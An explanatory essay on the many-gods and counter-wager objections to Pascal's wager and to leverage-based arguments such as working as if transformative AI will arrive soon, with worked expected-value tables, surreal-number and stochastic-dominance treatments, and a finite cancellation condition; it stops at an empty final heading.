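# Many-gods and counter-wager objections to acting on the hypotheses where actions matter most

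## Expected value, leverage and wagers

The many-gods objection is a reply to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's 17th-century argument for religious belief. Pascal held that someone unsure whether God exists should live as a believer, because a believer gains infinitely much if God exists and loses at most a finite amount if God does not. Critics answered that the same reasoning supports belief in other gods, whose demands conflict with those of Pascal's God, and can even support disbelief. If they are right, the argument favours every religion equally and cannot help anyone choose between them.

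A *wager*, in the broad sense that grew out of Pascal's argument, is any argument for an act that rests on how much the act would achieve if some hypothesis were true, rather than on the hypothesis being likely. Wagers also appear outside religion. Alan Hájek's *Pascal's Wager*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a 1970s proposal to ban all recombinant DNA research if there was "even the smallest possibility" of its producing an unstoppable killer bacterium. *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering* (Baumann 2020) collects wagers for people who want to prevent suffering, including the wager that the world contains far more sentient beings than anyone now knows of. Some people now argue for working as if AI will transform the world within a few years, because their work would matter most in that case.

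Critics can answer each of these arguments with a *counter-wager* based on a hypothesis under which the favoured act fails or does harm. How well this reply works depends on simple arithmetic.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, that person should find $80 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. People can also have credences about events that will happen at most once, such as the arrival of a new technology, where there are no past frequencies to consult.

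The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek's entry describes a game that costs $1 to play and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads. The player ends up $2 richer or $1 poorer, so the expected value is (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = $0.50. Refusing to play has an expected value of zero. On the standard theory of rational choice, a person who values money at face value should play.

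If the prize is cut to $2, the player gains or loses $1 and the expected value is zero, so there is no longer any reason to play or to refuse. Someone who raises a counter-wager is trying to show that the same is true of a gamble with much larger stakes.

### Leverage

Choices get harder when different acts do good under different hypotheses. *Leverage* is how much good an act or a resource does if a given hypothesis is true. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines it as the expected impact of a strategy conditional on a particular scenario. Leverage therefore depends on both the act and the hypothesis, so a researcher may have high leverage under a hypothesis where a donor has very little.

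Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 10% and the other has 90%. Act A does 20 units of good if the unlikely hypothesis is true, and none otherwise. Act B does 1 unit of good if the likely hypothesis is true, and none otherwise.

| | Unlikely hypothesis (10%) | Likely hypothesis (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 20 | 0 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| Act B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

Act A has more than twice the expected value of the alternative, although it has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The likely hypothesis is nine times as probable as the unlikely one, so the unlikely one determines the choice whenever its leverage is more than nine times as great.

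Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote this *leverage-based decision rule* as a formula for AI safety work. Let S be the problem of making AI safe if it comes soon, and L the same problem if it comes later. The value of a little extra work on S is

v(S) = p(S) × m(S),

where p(S) is the probability of facing that problem and m(S) is the probability that one more unit of work solves it. The formula for L is the same, and dividing one by the other gives

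v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [m(S) / m(L)].

The first ratio compares likelihoods and the second compares leverage. With the numbers in the table, their product is 1/9 × 20, or about 2.2.

The rule changes what a person should do, but not what they should believe. Someone who chooses act A still has 10% credence in the hypothesis behind it. Baumann wants people to keep wagers separate from actual probabilities because a hypothesis that guides one's daily work can easily start to feel likely.

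The table also contains two questionable zeros. One is the value of act A if the likely hypothesis is true. If act A instead did 2 units of harm in that case, its expected value would drop to 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and act B would have the higher expected value. Describing a wager only under the hypothesis where the act is beneficial leaves out this possible harm.

### Pascal's table

Pascal did not try to prove that God exists. He wanted to show that an unsure person has a practical reason to believe, or at least to take steps towards belief, such as attending mass. His notes run several arguments together, but philosophers usually mean the one that Hájek sets out in a table of two acts and two states of the world:

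| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The symbol ∞ stands for salvation, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ may be any finite numbers. Write p for the person's credence that God exists. The expected values are then:

- wagering for God: ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞
- wagering against God: f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite

Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount does not change it. So it does not matter whether p is one half or one in a trillion.

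Suppose the payoffs in the table are finite, with salvation worth a million units, a mistaken believer losing 1 unit, and the other two cells set to zero. Wagering for God then has the higher expected value only if p is above roughly one in a million. If the reward is a billion units, the threshold falls to one in a billion. If the reward is infinite, the threshold is zero, so wagering has the higher expected value for anyone whose credence in God is above zero.

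Pascal's argument needs the table, the positive credence, and the premise that a rational person picks the act with the highest expected value. Philosophers have disputed all three. The many-gods objection challenges the table, whose right-hand column groups together every possibility other than the God Pascal had in mind. Some of those possibilities are other gods with rewards of their own, and Denis Diderot remarked as early as 1746 that an imam could reason the same way.

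### A wager with ordinary numbers

The case for acting as if AI will arrive soon has a similar structure but much less extreme numbers. A person's *AI timelines* are a probability distribution over when AI will reach some stated level, so the dates depend on the level chosen. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected full automation of AI research and development around 2030 or 2031, but gave a median of about 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job.

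In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a probability distribution for when *transformative AI* will arrive. Ord uses the term loosely for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its makers did not intend. Ord's median year is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years from now and about a one in five chance of arrival within the next five years.

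*AI takeover* here means AI systems taking control of the world away from humanity. Forethought calculates the value of work to prevent takeover by multiplying how much the work lowers the probability of takeover by the value the future would have without one.

The short-timelines wager is the argument that people already working on AI safety should work as if transformative AI will arrive soon, even if they think it probably will not. Transformative AI may well be decades away, but there is a real chance, perhaps one in five, that it arrives within five years. If it does, these few people are almost the only ones with time to affect the outcome, so their work counts for more than it would if there were decades to prepare and many more people working on the problem.

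People can agree on a probability distribution and still disagree about this argument. Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement about timelines is of this kind, with some people focusing on the next few years because so much would be at stake, and others on later years because those are more likely.

The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that the risk of extinction, at least, does not present a Pascal's wager, because its probability is not minuscule. Its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years and heard answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%. The author's own estimate is nearer 1%, but the essay argues that people often reason competently about 1% chances, whereas they cannot do so about chances of one in a sextillion. A reader's comment replies that the suspicious number is instead the probability that the future will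 hold the septillions of people whom some advocates count among the stakes.

Both are partly right about the short-timelines wager. The probability of short timelines, p(S), is ordinary, but the chance that one person's year of work prevents a takeover can be very small. Cotton-Barratt's m(S) is a chance of that sort, so a very small number can enter the calculation through leverage. The most important difference from Pascal's wager here is that the stakes are finite. Halving the credence in short timelines while holding leverage fixed therefore halves the expected benefit under that hypothesis, so evidence about probabilities can change the verdict.

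### Waste, rivals and mirrors

A wager can disappoint the person who acts on it in three ways, and critics do not always keep them apart.

The effort may be *wasted*, because the hypothesis turns out false and the act achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt saw that this would put people off, since someone who spends twenty years preparing for early AI will very probably find that it looks like "a waste of time afterwards". The expected value calculation already accounts for this possibility, so it is no objection to a wager. Act A in the example above had the higher expected value even though it achieved nothing nine times out of ten.

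A *rival hypothesis* is one on which the large reward comes from a different act than the one chosen. In religion, it is that another god exists and saves only that god's own followers. With AI, it might be that transformative AI is decades away and the big gains come from slow projects that a person in a hurry passed over, such as founding a research field or training promising students.

The act that a wager favours may also cause a loss about as large as the gain it promises. A hypothesis on which this happens is a *mirror hypothesis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* cite the philosopher Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who do not. With AI, Cotton-Barratt raised the worry that a large and confident effort aimed at early AI would look silly if AI came late, which would make it harder to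 win attention for the later danger. That would be *backfire*, in which acting turns out worse than not acting, but it would fit a mirror hypothesis only if the loss were about as large as the gain.

A numerical example shows how a rival differs from a mirror. Suppose acts A and B each take 1 unit of effort, and A brings 20 units if the wager's hypothesis is true, which has a 10% probability. Now add, in turn, a rival hypothesis under which B brings 20 units and a mirror hypothesis under which A destroys 20 units, each with a 10% probability.

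| Opposed hypothesis | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rival (10%) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Mirror (10%) | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | −1 | 0 |

The rival hypothesis removes the reason to prefer A to B, but either is still better than doing nothing. With the mirror hypothesis, there is no reason to act at all, and acting only takes effort. Some defenders of Pascal rely on this difference. Jeff Jordan, whose reply Hájek reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a person faced with many gods to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer one. He concludes that it is better to pick some god than none. This is sensible advice when the alternatives are rivals, but it loses its force if a perverse master is as probable as the god one picks.

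### The objection in premises

Stated for wagers in general, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For every hypothesis on which an act has high leverage, there is an opposed hypothesis, either a rival or a mirror.
2. The two hypotheses are equally probable.
3. The stakes match, so that the act loses or forgoes as much under the opposed hypothesis as it gains under the original.
4. Therefore the wager gives no reason to act.

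Strictly, the conclusion follows only for mirrors. An equal rival supports the weaker conclusion that the wager gives no reason to choose this act over the rival one.

Premise 1 is easy to support, since anyone with a little imagination can make up a perverse god. Premise 2 is much harder to support because it requires *evidential symmetry*, which means that one's evidence gives no more reason to believe one hypothesis than the other. Being able to describe a hypothesis does not establish this symmetry. Premise 2 also assumes that a person has credences on such matters to compare.

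With finite stakes, premises 2 and 3 can make up for each other's failures. A mirror that is half as probable as the original but twice as damaging cancels it exactly, because only the product of probability and stake enters the sum. This doesn't work with infinite stakes, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is the same infinity. The premises therefore need to be examined separately, starting with the infinite case, for which critics first devised the objection.

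## Rival gods and infinite rewards

### From the imam to the sceptic's god

Readers in Paris were questioning Pascal's odds years before Diderot made his remark about the imam. McKenna (2013), in an edition of the clandestine manuscript *Réflexions sur l'argument de M. Pascal et de M. Locke*, traces the first mention of the manuscript to February 1737. Pascal had compared God's existence to a coin toss, with equal chances on both sides because nobody can settle the question. The anonymous author replied that ignorance does not make chances equal. If it did, any imaginary monster would have an even chance of existing. The author held that the odds have to come from weighing the arguments for and against.

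In *Pensées philosophiques* (1746), Diderot stated the principle behind his remark, that reasoning which proves a case for two parties proves it for neither. He was writing about martyrs. If fanatics die for their faith as true believers do, a martyr's death cannot show which faith is true. The same principle applies to a promise of paradise when more than one religion makes it.

Later philosophers lengthened the list of gods. J. L. Mackie added those of the Anabaptists and the Mormons, along with Kali and Odin. James Cargile had already shown in 1966 that the list is endless by imagining, for each real number *x*, a god who prefers contemplating *x* to any other activity. These gods can be imagined without drawing on any scripture. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they damage the wager only if their demands conflict. If God also saves people who are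 wrong about his favourite number, a believer does not need to know which number it is.

The god who causes Pascal's defenders the most trouble saves sceptics and rejects believers. The philosopher Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, credits Jeff Jordan with tracing the first use of this god against Pascal to Leslie Stephen in 1898. David Hume had made a similar point in the 18th century without mentioning the wager. He wrote that if a god did take offence at human folly, only the philosophical sceptics would have a claim to mercy, because they try to suspend judgement on matters so far beyond them.

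### Two gods, then three

Duncan enlarges Pascal's table one god at a time. He starts with a god who saves only Christians and a god who saves only Muslims. Under either god, outsiders cease to exist at death instead of being punished forever, so every payoff except salvation is finite.

| | Christian-favouring god | Muslim-favouring god | No god | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
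| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Choose non-theism | finite | finite | finite | finite |

Diderot was right that the wager gives no reason to choose Christianity over Islam, because both have the same infinite expected value. But this does not help the non-believer, since both religions offer some chance of an infinite reward and non-theism offers none. A person who follows expected value still has to choose one of the religions.

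A non-believer might add a generous god who saves everyone, which would make the expected values of Christianity, Islam and non-belief all infinite. Duncan thinks a defender of Pascal has a good answer, which is that non-belief is still the riskier bet. The non-believer wins only if the generous god exists, while a Christian or a Muslim also wins if their own god exists. But this answer compares the chances of winning an infinite reward, and in Pascal's arithmetic those chances make no difference as long as they are above zero.

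The sceptic-favouring god gives the non-believer a column too:

| | Christian-favouring god | Muslim-favouring god | Sceptic-favouring god | No god | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Choose non-theism | finite | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |

The table is now symmetrical, and non-theism does as well as either religion. The non-believer only has to admit that the sceptic-favouring god might exist, and does not have to believe in it, which would be a kind of theism.

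Duncan calls this version of the objection "ambitious" because it is meant to defeat the wager if the sceptic-favouring god has any probability above zero. Pascal argues that any probability above zero is enough in the case of his own God, and the objector is trying to use the same reasoning against him.

Many philosophers accept a principle called *regularity*, on which a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions. This principle counts against a defender who tries to give the sceptic-favouring god a probability of exactly zero. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, observes that Pascal ought to welcome regularity, because it supplies a reason he never gave for assigning God a positive probability. A defender who relies on regularity for that reason must also apply it to the sceptic-favouring god.

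James Franklin defends Pascal on historical grounds. He argues that the wager addressed worldly Parisians of about 1660, for whom only Catholicism and atheism had any probability. Paul Saka replies that these people knew of Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the pagan religions of antiquity and the New World, and could easily see that there might be others. Even if Franklin is right, his defence would protect the wager only for people who take no other religion seriously.

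### Ties and undefined sums

The ties in Duncan's table come from the arithmetic of infinity, and similar ties appear even when there is only one god. Hájek imagines someone who tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as wagering outright. So does wagering only if a lottery ticket wins. Even someone who ignores the question and goes out for a beer has some chance of ending up a believer, and therefore an infinite expected value. Because the exact probability of the reward makes no difference in Pascal's argument, going out for a beer has the same expected value as making a determined effort to believe.

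Expected values can't be compared once infinite punishments are added to infinite rewards. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers (2019) suppose that each religion has a hell as well as a heaven. They also borrow a possibility from Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, that undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. They call this view "Atheism+". Every choice then carries some chance of +∞ and some chance of −∞, so its expected value includes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

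The sum ∞ − ∞ has no consistent value. Suppose it were zero. Adding 1 to infinity leaves infinity, so (∞ + 1) − ∞ would also be zero. But rearranging that expression as 1 + (∞ − ∞) gives 1. Mathematicians therefore leave ∞ − ∞ undefined. A person can choose either option when two are tied, but an undefined expected value provides no ranking at all.

Both results may satisfy an ambitious objector because they leave no reason to choose Pascal's God, but they also leave no reason to do anything else. Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this problem, which he calls "Pascal's Revenge", to people who reject the wager. Someone who thinks Pascal is probably wrong, but gives a tiny probability to all his premises being true, multiplies that probability by infinity and faces the same many-way tie. Since people can make reasonable choices, something must be wrong with this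 way of handling infinite rewards, and any repair may also change the conclusion about rival gods.

### Letting probability break the tie

Duncan uses an example with two free lottery tickets to argue for a repair. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. The SAFE BET ticket pays a million dollars if a black marble comes out, and the LONG SHOT ticket pays the same if the white one does. Everyone should take SAFE BET, even if the prize is a trillion units of happiness, and it is very hard to believe that this changes when the prize becomes infinite. Yet both tickets then have infinite expected value, so standard theory treats them as equally good.

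Any method that ranks SAFE BET above LONG SHOT has to take the probability of an infinite reward into account, and Duncan sees no way to limit such a method to lotteries. If the method also applies to gods, non-theism is as good a bet as Christianity only if the god who favours sceptics is at least as probable as the god who favours Christians. The ambitious objection then fails, because it was supposed to work as long as the sceptic-favouring god had any probability above zero.

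The analogy is weak in one respect, because the probabilities of gods, unlike the odds in a lottery, are unknown. An objector can still say that people should not assign probabilities to gods at all. But someone who makes the ambitious objection cannot say this, because that objection requires the sceptic-favouring god to have a probability above zero.

George Schlesinger proposed the simplest repair, which is to choose, among options with infinite expected value, the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. This rule selects SAFE BET, and it favours wagering outright over tossing a coin first. Hájek finds the rule plausible, but notes that it appears nowhere in Pascal and that Roy Sorensen rejects it.

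Schlesinger's rule breaks some ties but not all. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) describe three gambles on a fair coin, each with an infinite reward for heads. Tails brings nothing in one gamble, a gain of 10,000 units in another and a loss of 10,000 in the third. The gamble with the gain is obviously the best, but all three have a 50% chance of the infinite reward, so the rule cannot rank one above another.

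Hell is a more serious problem because the rule covers infinite expected values but not undefined ones, so it does not apply once an option carries any risk of infinite punishment. Extending it to such cases would have terrible implications. People would have to prefer a 51% chance of heaven and a 49% chance of hell to a 50% chance of heaven and a 50% chance of an ordinary life.

### Angry gods

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), the philosopher Christian Tarsney relies here on *stochastic dominance* instead of expected values. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every possible payoff, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that payoff or better, and for some payoff it gives a higher chance. Checking this requires only an ordering of outcomes from worst to best, so it avoids adding or multiplying infinities.

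Tarsney's "Angry God" case offers two options that both carry a risk of infinite punishment:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite punishment (−∞) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 9 units | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Infinite reward (+∞) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Chance of 9 units or better | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Both options' expected values contain ∞ − ∞, so they are undefined. Still, option 2 has a 99% chance of at least 9 units, compared with 91% for option 1, and a 9% chance of the infinite reward, compared with 1%. Wherever the options differ in their chance of reaching a given level of reward, option 2 has the higher chance, so a rational person must choose it.

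Stochastic dominance also ranks SAFE BET above LONG SHOT and orders the three coin gambles correctly. Its only premise is that people should prefer better chances of better outcomes, which is hard to dispute. But it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Suppose one religion offers a 20% chance of heaven and a 5% chance of hell, and another offers 10% and 1%, with the same ordinary life otherwise. The first gives a better chance of heaven and the second a better chance of avoiding hell, so neither dominates.

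A lower finite payoff can also block dominance. In another of Tarsney's cases, a person chooses between 10 units for certain and a wager that gives 9 units with probability 0.99 and an infinite reward with probability 0.01. The wager has infinite expected value, but it does not dominate because the safe option is more likely to bring at least 10 units, so a person may turn it down. Similarly, serving the more probable of two rival gods does not dominate serving the other if it leaves a person slightly worse off in this life.

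Tarsney narrows this gap by adding *background uncertainty*, a person's uncertainty about how much value there will be whatever they choose. Someone who cares about the total value in the world has a great deal of this uncertainty. When a large and uncertain quantity is added to both options, the safe one no longer guarantees any particular total, and the wager can dominate it. In one example with background uncertainty on a scale of 1,000 units, a 1% chance of an infinite reward dominates any certain gain up to slightly more than 10 units. The person must choose the wager over a gain of that size but may refuse it for a much larger one. This result is weaker than Pascal's view that the reward justified any finite sacrifice.

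### Surreal rewards

Chen and Rubio keep expected value but replace the infinity with *surreal numbers*, a system that the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1970s. It contains all the ordinary numbers, infinite numbers such as ω (omega), and *infinitesimals* such as 1/ω, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Infinite surreal numbers obey the familiar rules of arithmetic, so half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more than ω, and ω − ω is zero.

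A 90% chance of heaven with a 10% chance of hell is now worth 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω. With the chances reversed it is worth −0.8ω, and an even chance of each is worth 0. The sums are no longer undefined, and probability affects every comparison.

Chen and Rubio test the method on three gods. Zeus rewards his followers and damns everyone else. Athena saves everybody. Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else. An ordinary life without any god is worth 100 units. In case 1, the person has credences of 0.5 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena, 0.1 in Apollo and 0.1 in no god. In case 2, the credences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5.

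| | Zeus | Athena | Apollo | No god | Expected value, case 1 | Expected value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 | 0.7ω + 10 | 0.1ω + 50 |
| Follow Athena or Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 | −0.3ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 50 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 | −0.1ω + 10 | 0.3ω + 50 |

Following Zeus is best in case 1 and atheism is best in case 2. Chen and Rubio attribute the second result to a credence that favours atheism, but the 0.5 credence that no god exists adds the same 50 units to every row, so it doesn't affect which option is best. Athena makes no difference either, since she treats everyone alike. The choice between following Zeus and being an atheist depends only on whether Zeus is more probable than Apollo. Someone 98% sure that no god exists would still have to compare the remaining possibilities.

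Hájek had earlier considered surreal rewards and doubted that they fit Pascal's theology. Pascal thought salvation was the best thing possible and could not be improved, whereas a reward of ω + 1 is better than one of ω. Chen and Rubio reply that they are more interested in finding a workable theory than in reproducing Pascal's views, and they doubt that it is rational to be indifferent between salvation and salvation plus an apple.

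The objector can also appeal to infinitesimal credences. Hájek suggests that someone with no reason to favour any of Cargile's infinitely many gods might spread credence evenly among them, giving each an infinitesimal share. A credence of 1/ω in a reward of ω is worth exactly 1 unit, and an ordinary life may easily be worth more. The manuscript of 1737 contains an early form of this argument. Because Christian doctrine says that few people are saved, its author concluded that a believer has an infinitely small chance of an infinitely great happiness, and that the two cancel. The modern version depends on the even spread, because someone who gives Pascal's God a non-infinitesimal credence, even one in a billion, still has an infinite expected reward.

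### Gods who outbid each other

In Chen and Rubio's table, every god offers the same infinity, but surreal numbers include an endless hierarchy of infinities, some infinitely larger than others. They also try a version where Apollo's reward is of a higher order than anything Zeus offers or threatens. Atheism is then the best choice even in case 1, where Zeus is five times as probable as Apollo. Any ordinary probability for Apollo, even one in a trillion, would be enough. Wagering on Zeus can be the better choice only if the person's credence in Apollo is infinitesimal and small enough to offset the larger reward.

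This brings back the ambitious objection in a new form. An objector can no longer rely on the mere possibility of a god who offers sceptics the same heaven, but could still rely on the mere possibility of one who offers them an incomparably better heaven. A defender of Pascal could reply by proposing a god who offers believers a heaven that is better still, but anyone arguing for a different wager could do the same.

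Jackson and Rogers avoid such a contest by limiting what a god can give. They assume that a finite being can enjoy only a finite amount of happiness at any moment, though it may do so for ever. They then compare the expected values of religions over longer and longer periods and find the ratio these values approach. An eternity at 100 units of happiness a day is therefore a hundred times as good as an eternity at 1 unit a day, even though both totals are infinite.

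Jackson and Rogers give the example of Peter, who has a credence of 0.5 in atheism and divides the rest among seven religious or philosophical views. Over the first hundred years, atheism has the highest expected value. But its payoffs then stop, and the views that include an eternal afterlife gradually overtake it. Islam eventually has the highest expected value, although Peter gives it a credence of only 0.03. He gives the same credence to Hinduism and to Mormonism, but he thinks the Islamic hell is twice as painful as theirs, so he has more to gain by avoiding it. Peter's numbers are invented, and Jackson and Rogers accept that someone with a high enough credence in Atheism+ should remain an atheist.

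The limit on momentary happiness is essential to this method. Without it, Jackson and Rogers admit, a "super-worldview" could promise so much happiness per day that it would win even at an extremely low credence. They also respond to the objection that there are infinitely many possible gods, arguing that every decision involves infinitely many ways the world could be and people still manage to decide by leaving most of them out. That is true of ordinary decisions, but people can usually ignore remote possibilities because little depends on them. When rewards are infinite, everything might depend on a remote possibility.

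Paul Bartha's model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, treats the wager as a series of decisions. In each round, a person raises or lowers the probability of each god in proportion to how good a bet that god seemed in the previous round, much as natural selection changes the mix of a population. Only probabilities that this process would leave unchanged are a sound basis for choice. Bartha shows that some assignments meet this condition, which he sees as partly vindicating Pascal. But the model lets a reward's attractiveness change the probability that it exists, and anyone who wants credences to follow evidence will object to that.

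Suppose a person gives the Christian-favouring god a credence of 1% and the sceptic-favouring god one in a million, and both offer the same heaven. On Pascal's arithmetic, the two bets are equally good. With surreal rewards, Christianity is about 10,000 times as good a bet. Once probabilities affect the comparison, the mere possibility of a rival does not cancel a wager, provided that the rival cannot offer a larger reward. An objector has to show that the rival is about as probable as the original, and Duncan defends a modest version of the objection along these lines. Pascal's defenders hoped to recommend belief to anyone with the slightest credence in God, but they now have to argue that their God is more probable than the rivals, so the wager is no longer what Chen and Rubio call "an end run around the evidence".

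## How much cancels when the stakes are finite

Pascal argued from finite stakes before he brought in eternity. He supposed that God is as likely to exist as not, and that wagering for God means staking one life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, the bet would break even if the prize were two lives, since its expected value would be (½ × 2) − 1 = 0. If the prize were three lives, the expected value would be half a life, and refusing would be imprudent.

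This calculation leaves out any chance that wagering makes things worse. Including that chance shows how much of a wager's value a given counter-wager cancels.

### The cancellation condition

Suppose a town is thinking of building a flood barrier. If the river floods, the barrier will save property worth V. If heavy rain floods the town instead, the barrier will trap the water and add damage worth W. Let p be the probability of a river flood and q the probability of a rain flood, and assume that the two will not happen together. The barrier costs c whatever the weather does. The expected value of building it is

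p(V − c) + q(−W − c) + (1 − p − q)(−c) = pV − qW − c.

The town should therefore build if

pV − qW > c.

The left side is the barrier's *net leverage*, meaning a wager's expected benefit minus the expected losses under mirror hypotheses. If there are several mirror hypotheses, we subtract the probability of each times its loss. The cost c should include the value of the best alternative use of the money, since building the barrier may be better than leaving the money in the bank but worse than building a hospital.

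When the stakes are equal, so that W = V, the condition becomes

(p − q)V > c.

The same inequality applies to rival acts. If act A brings a gain of V with probability p, and act B brings a gain of W with probability q, A is better when pV − qW is greater than A's cost minus B's. Here qW is the expected gain forgone by choosing A, rather than expected damage.

### Duncan's modest objection

The modest version of the many-gods objection that Duncan defends is the rival form of this condition. He replaces the infinite value of salvation with H, an "arbitrarily large" finite number, which means one large enough to make any worldly gain or loss trivial beside it. Let p_c be the probability of the Christian-favouring god and p_s that of the sceptic-favouring god. All the payoffs except H are worldly. Duncan weights them by their probabilities and collects them into a single term, f_a, which is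 how much better off in worldly terms a person can expect to be as a non-believer than as a Christian. Christianity has the higher expected value if

p_c − p_s > f_a / H.

Suppose f_a is 100 units and H is a trillion. The right side is then one in ten billion, and a larger H would bring it even closer to zero. So for practical purposes, belief beats unbelief exactly when the Christian-favouring god is the more probable of the two.

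Duncan gives an example where p_c is 0.00002 and p_s is 0.00001. With the same H and f_a, the difference between these probabilities is worth 10 million units to the Christian, against a worldly loss of 100. The wager can therefore still favour belief in a god who almost certainly does not exist. But Duncan doubts that anyone has reason to think p_c is larger than p_s, because he thinks scripture supports one god and morality the other.

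Hájek rejected a finite heaven because any finite reward could be larger. A perfect God would then be settling for less than the best, and rival sects could keep raising their offers. Duncan answers that H represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good, not the amount of good it contains. This prevents sects from outbidding each other, but only because it gives every god the same H. A flood barrier, by contrast, saves or ruins property with an actual value, so a critic can look for a mirror hypothesis with a larger stake than the original.

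Duncan also considers someone whose credence in God is as small as 1/H, which would make the chance of a heaven worth H worth only one unit. He replies by choosing a larger H. But if the person's credence falls every time the promised reward rises, no H is large enough, and Duncan would then call the expected value indeterminate.

### Exact and partial cancellation

Suppose the town has a 10% chance of a river flood, and the $2 million barrier would save $100 million if the flood came. The table adds different mirror hypotheses to this wager. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

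| Mirror hypothesis | q | W | pV | qW | Net leverage | After cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Equal probability and stakes | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Half the probability, equal stakes | 5% | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Equal probability, smaller loss | 10% | 40 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Equal probability, larger loss | 10% | 150 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −7 |

When the mirror matches the wager in both respects, the cancellation is exact and the town would be paying $2 million for nothing. When a river flood is twice as likely as a rain flood, half of the original expected gain remains. This would also be true if the probabilities were 0.02% and 0.01%, because the fraction that remains depends only on ratios:

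1 − (q/p) × (W/V).

With equal stakes, a wager three times as probable as its mirror keeps two thirds of its expected gain, one ten times as probable keeps nine tenths, and one only 1% more probable keeps about 1%.

In the last two rows, the town has no more reason to expect one kind of flood than the other, but the two possibilities do not cancel. The town should build the barrier if the possible damage is $40 million and should not if the damage is $150 million. A critic who shows that two hypotheses are equally probable still has to compare the stakes.

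Partial cancellation can still reverse a decision. If the barrier cost $6 million, building it would have an expected surplus of $4 million without a mirror. A mirror half as probable as the wager would reduce the net leverage to $5 million, and the town would expect to lose $1 million by building. A counter-wager defeats an act when qW is larger than pV − c, the act's original surplus. If c is small relative to pV, the counter-wager must nearly match the wager to do this, but if pV barely exceeds c, a much weaker one is enough.

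### Vast and moderate stakes

With equal stakes, an act is worth doing only if the two probabilities differ by more than c/V. For the $2 million barrier, c/V is 2/100, or two percentage points. The town should not build if the chance of a rain flood is 9%, even though a river flood is more likely. With stakes of this size, the wager fails even if the two probabilities are only roughly equal.

If an act costs 1,000 units and has a stake of 10¹⁵ units on each side, the required gap falls to one in a trillion. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.0999999, the act has a net leverage of 100 million units, far more than its cost. If the two credences are swapped, the act is just as harmful. Whether to act therefore depends on which credence is larger, but nobody can tell credences apart at the seventh decimal place.

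A critic can't dismiss a wager with vast stakes by saying that the possibilities roughly balance, because the remainder may still be enormous. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this point about promises to save astronomical numbers of lives. A defender also has to account for the mirror hypothesis when multiplying a small credence by a vast reward, because a slightly larger credence in the mirror would make the act's value hugely negative. We might be able to say only that the act is either extremely good or extremely bad, without knowing which.

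Errors are much less serious when the stakes are moderate. If the town puts the chance of a river flood at 10% when it should be 10.1%, its estimate of the barrier's value is off by $100,000. The same error about the vast wager would amount to a trillion units. Far-fetched mirrors also matter little at this scale. A mirror with a probability of one in a million and a loss of $100 million lowers the barrier's expected value by only $100. To defeat a wager with moderate stakes, a critic has to describe a mirror with a substantial probability, since a less probable one only reduces the wager's expected value somewhat.

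### When pairing off fails

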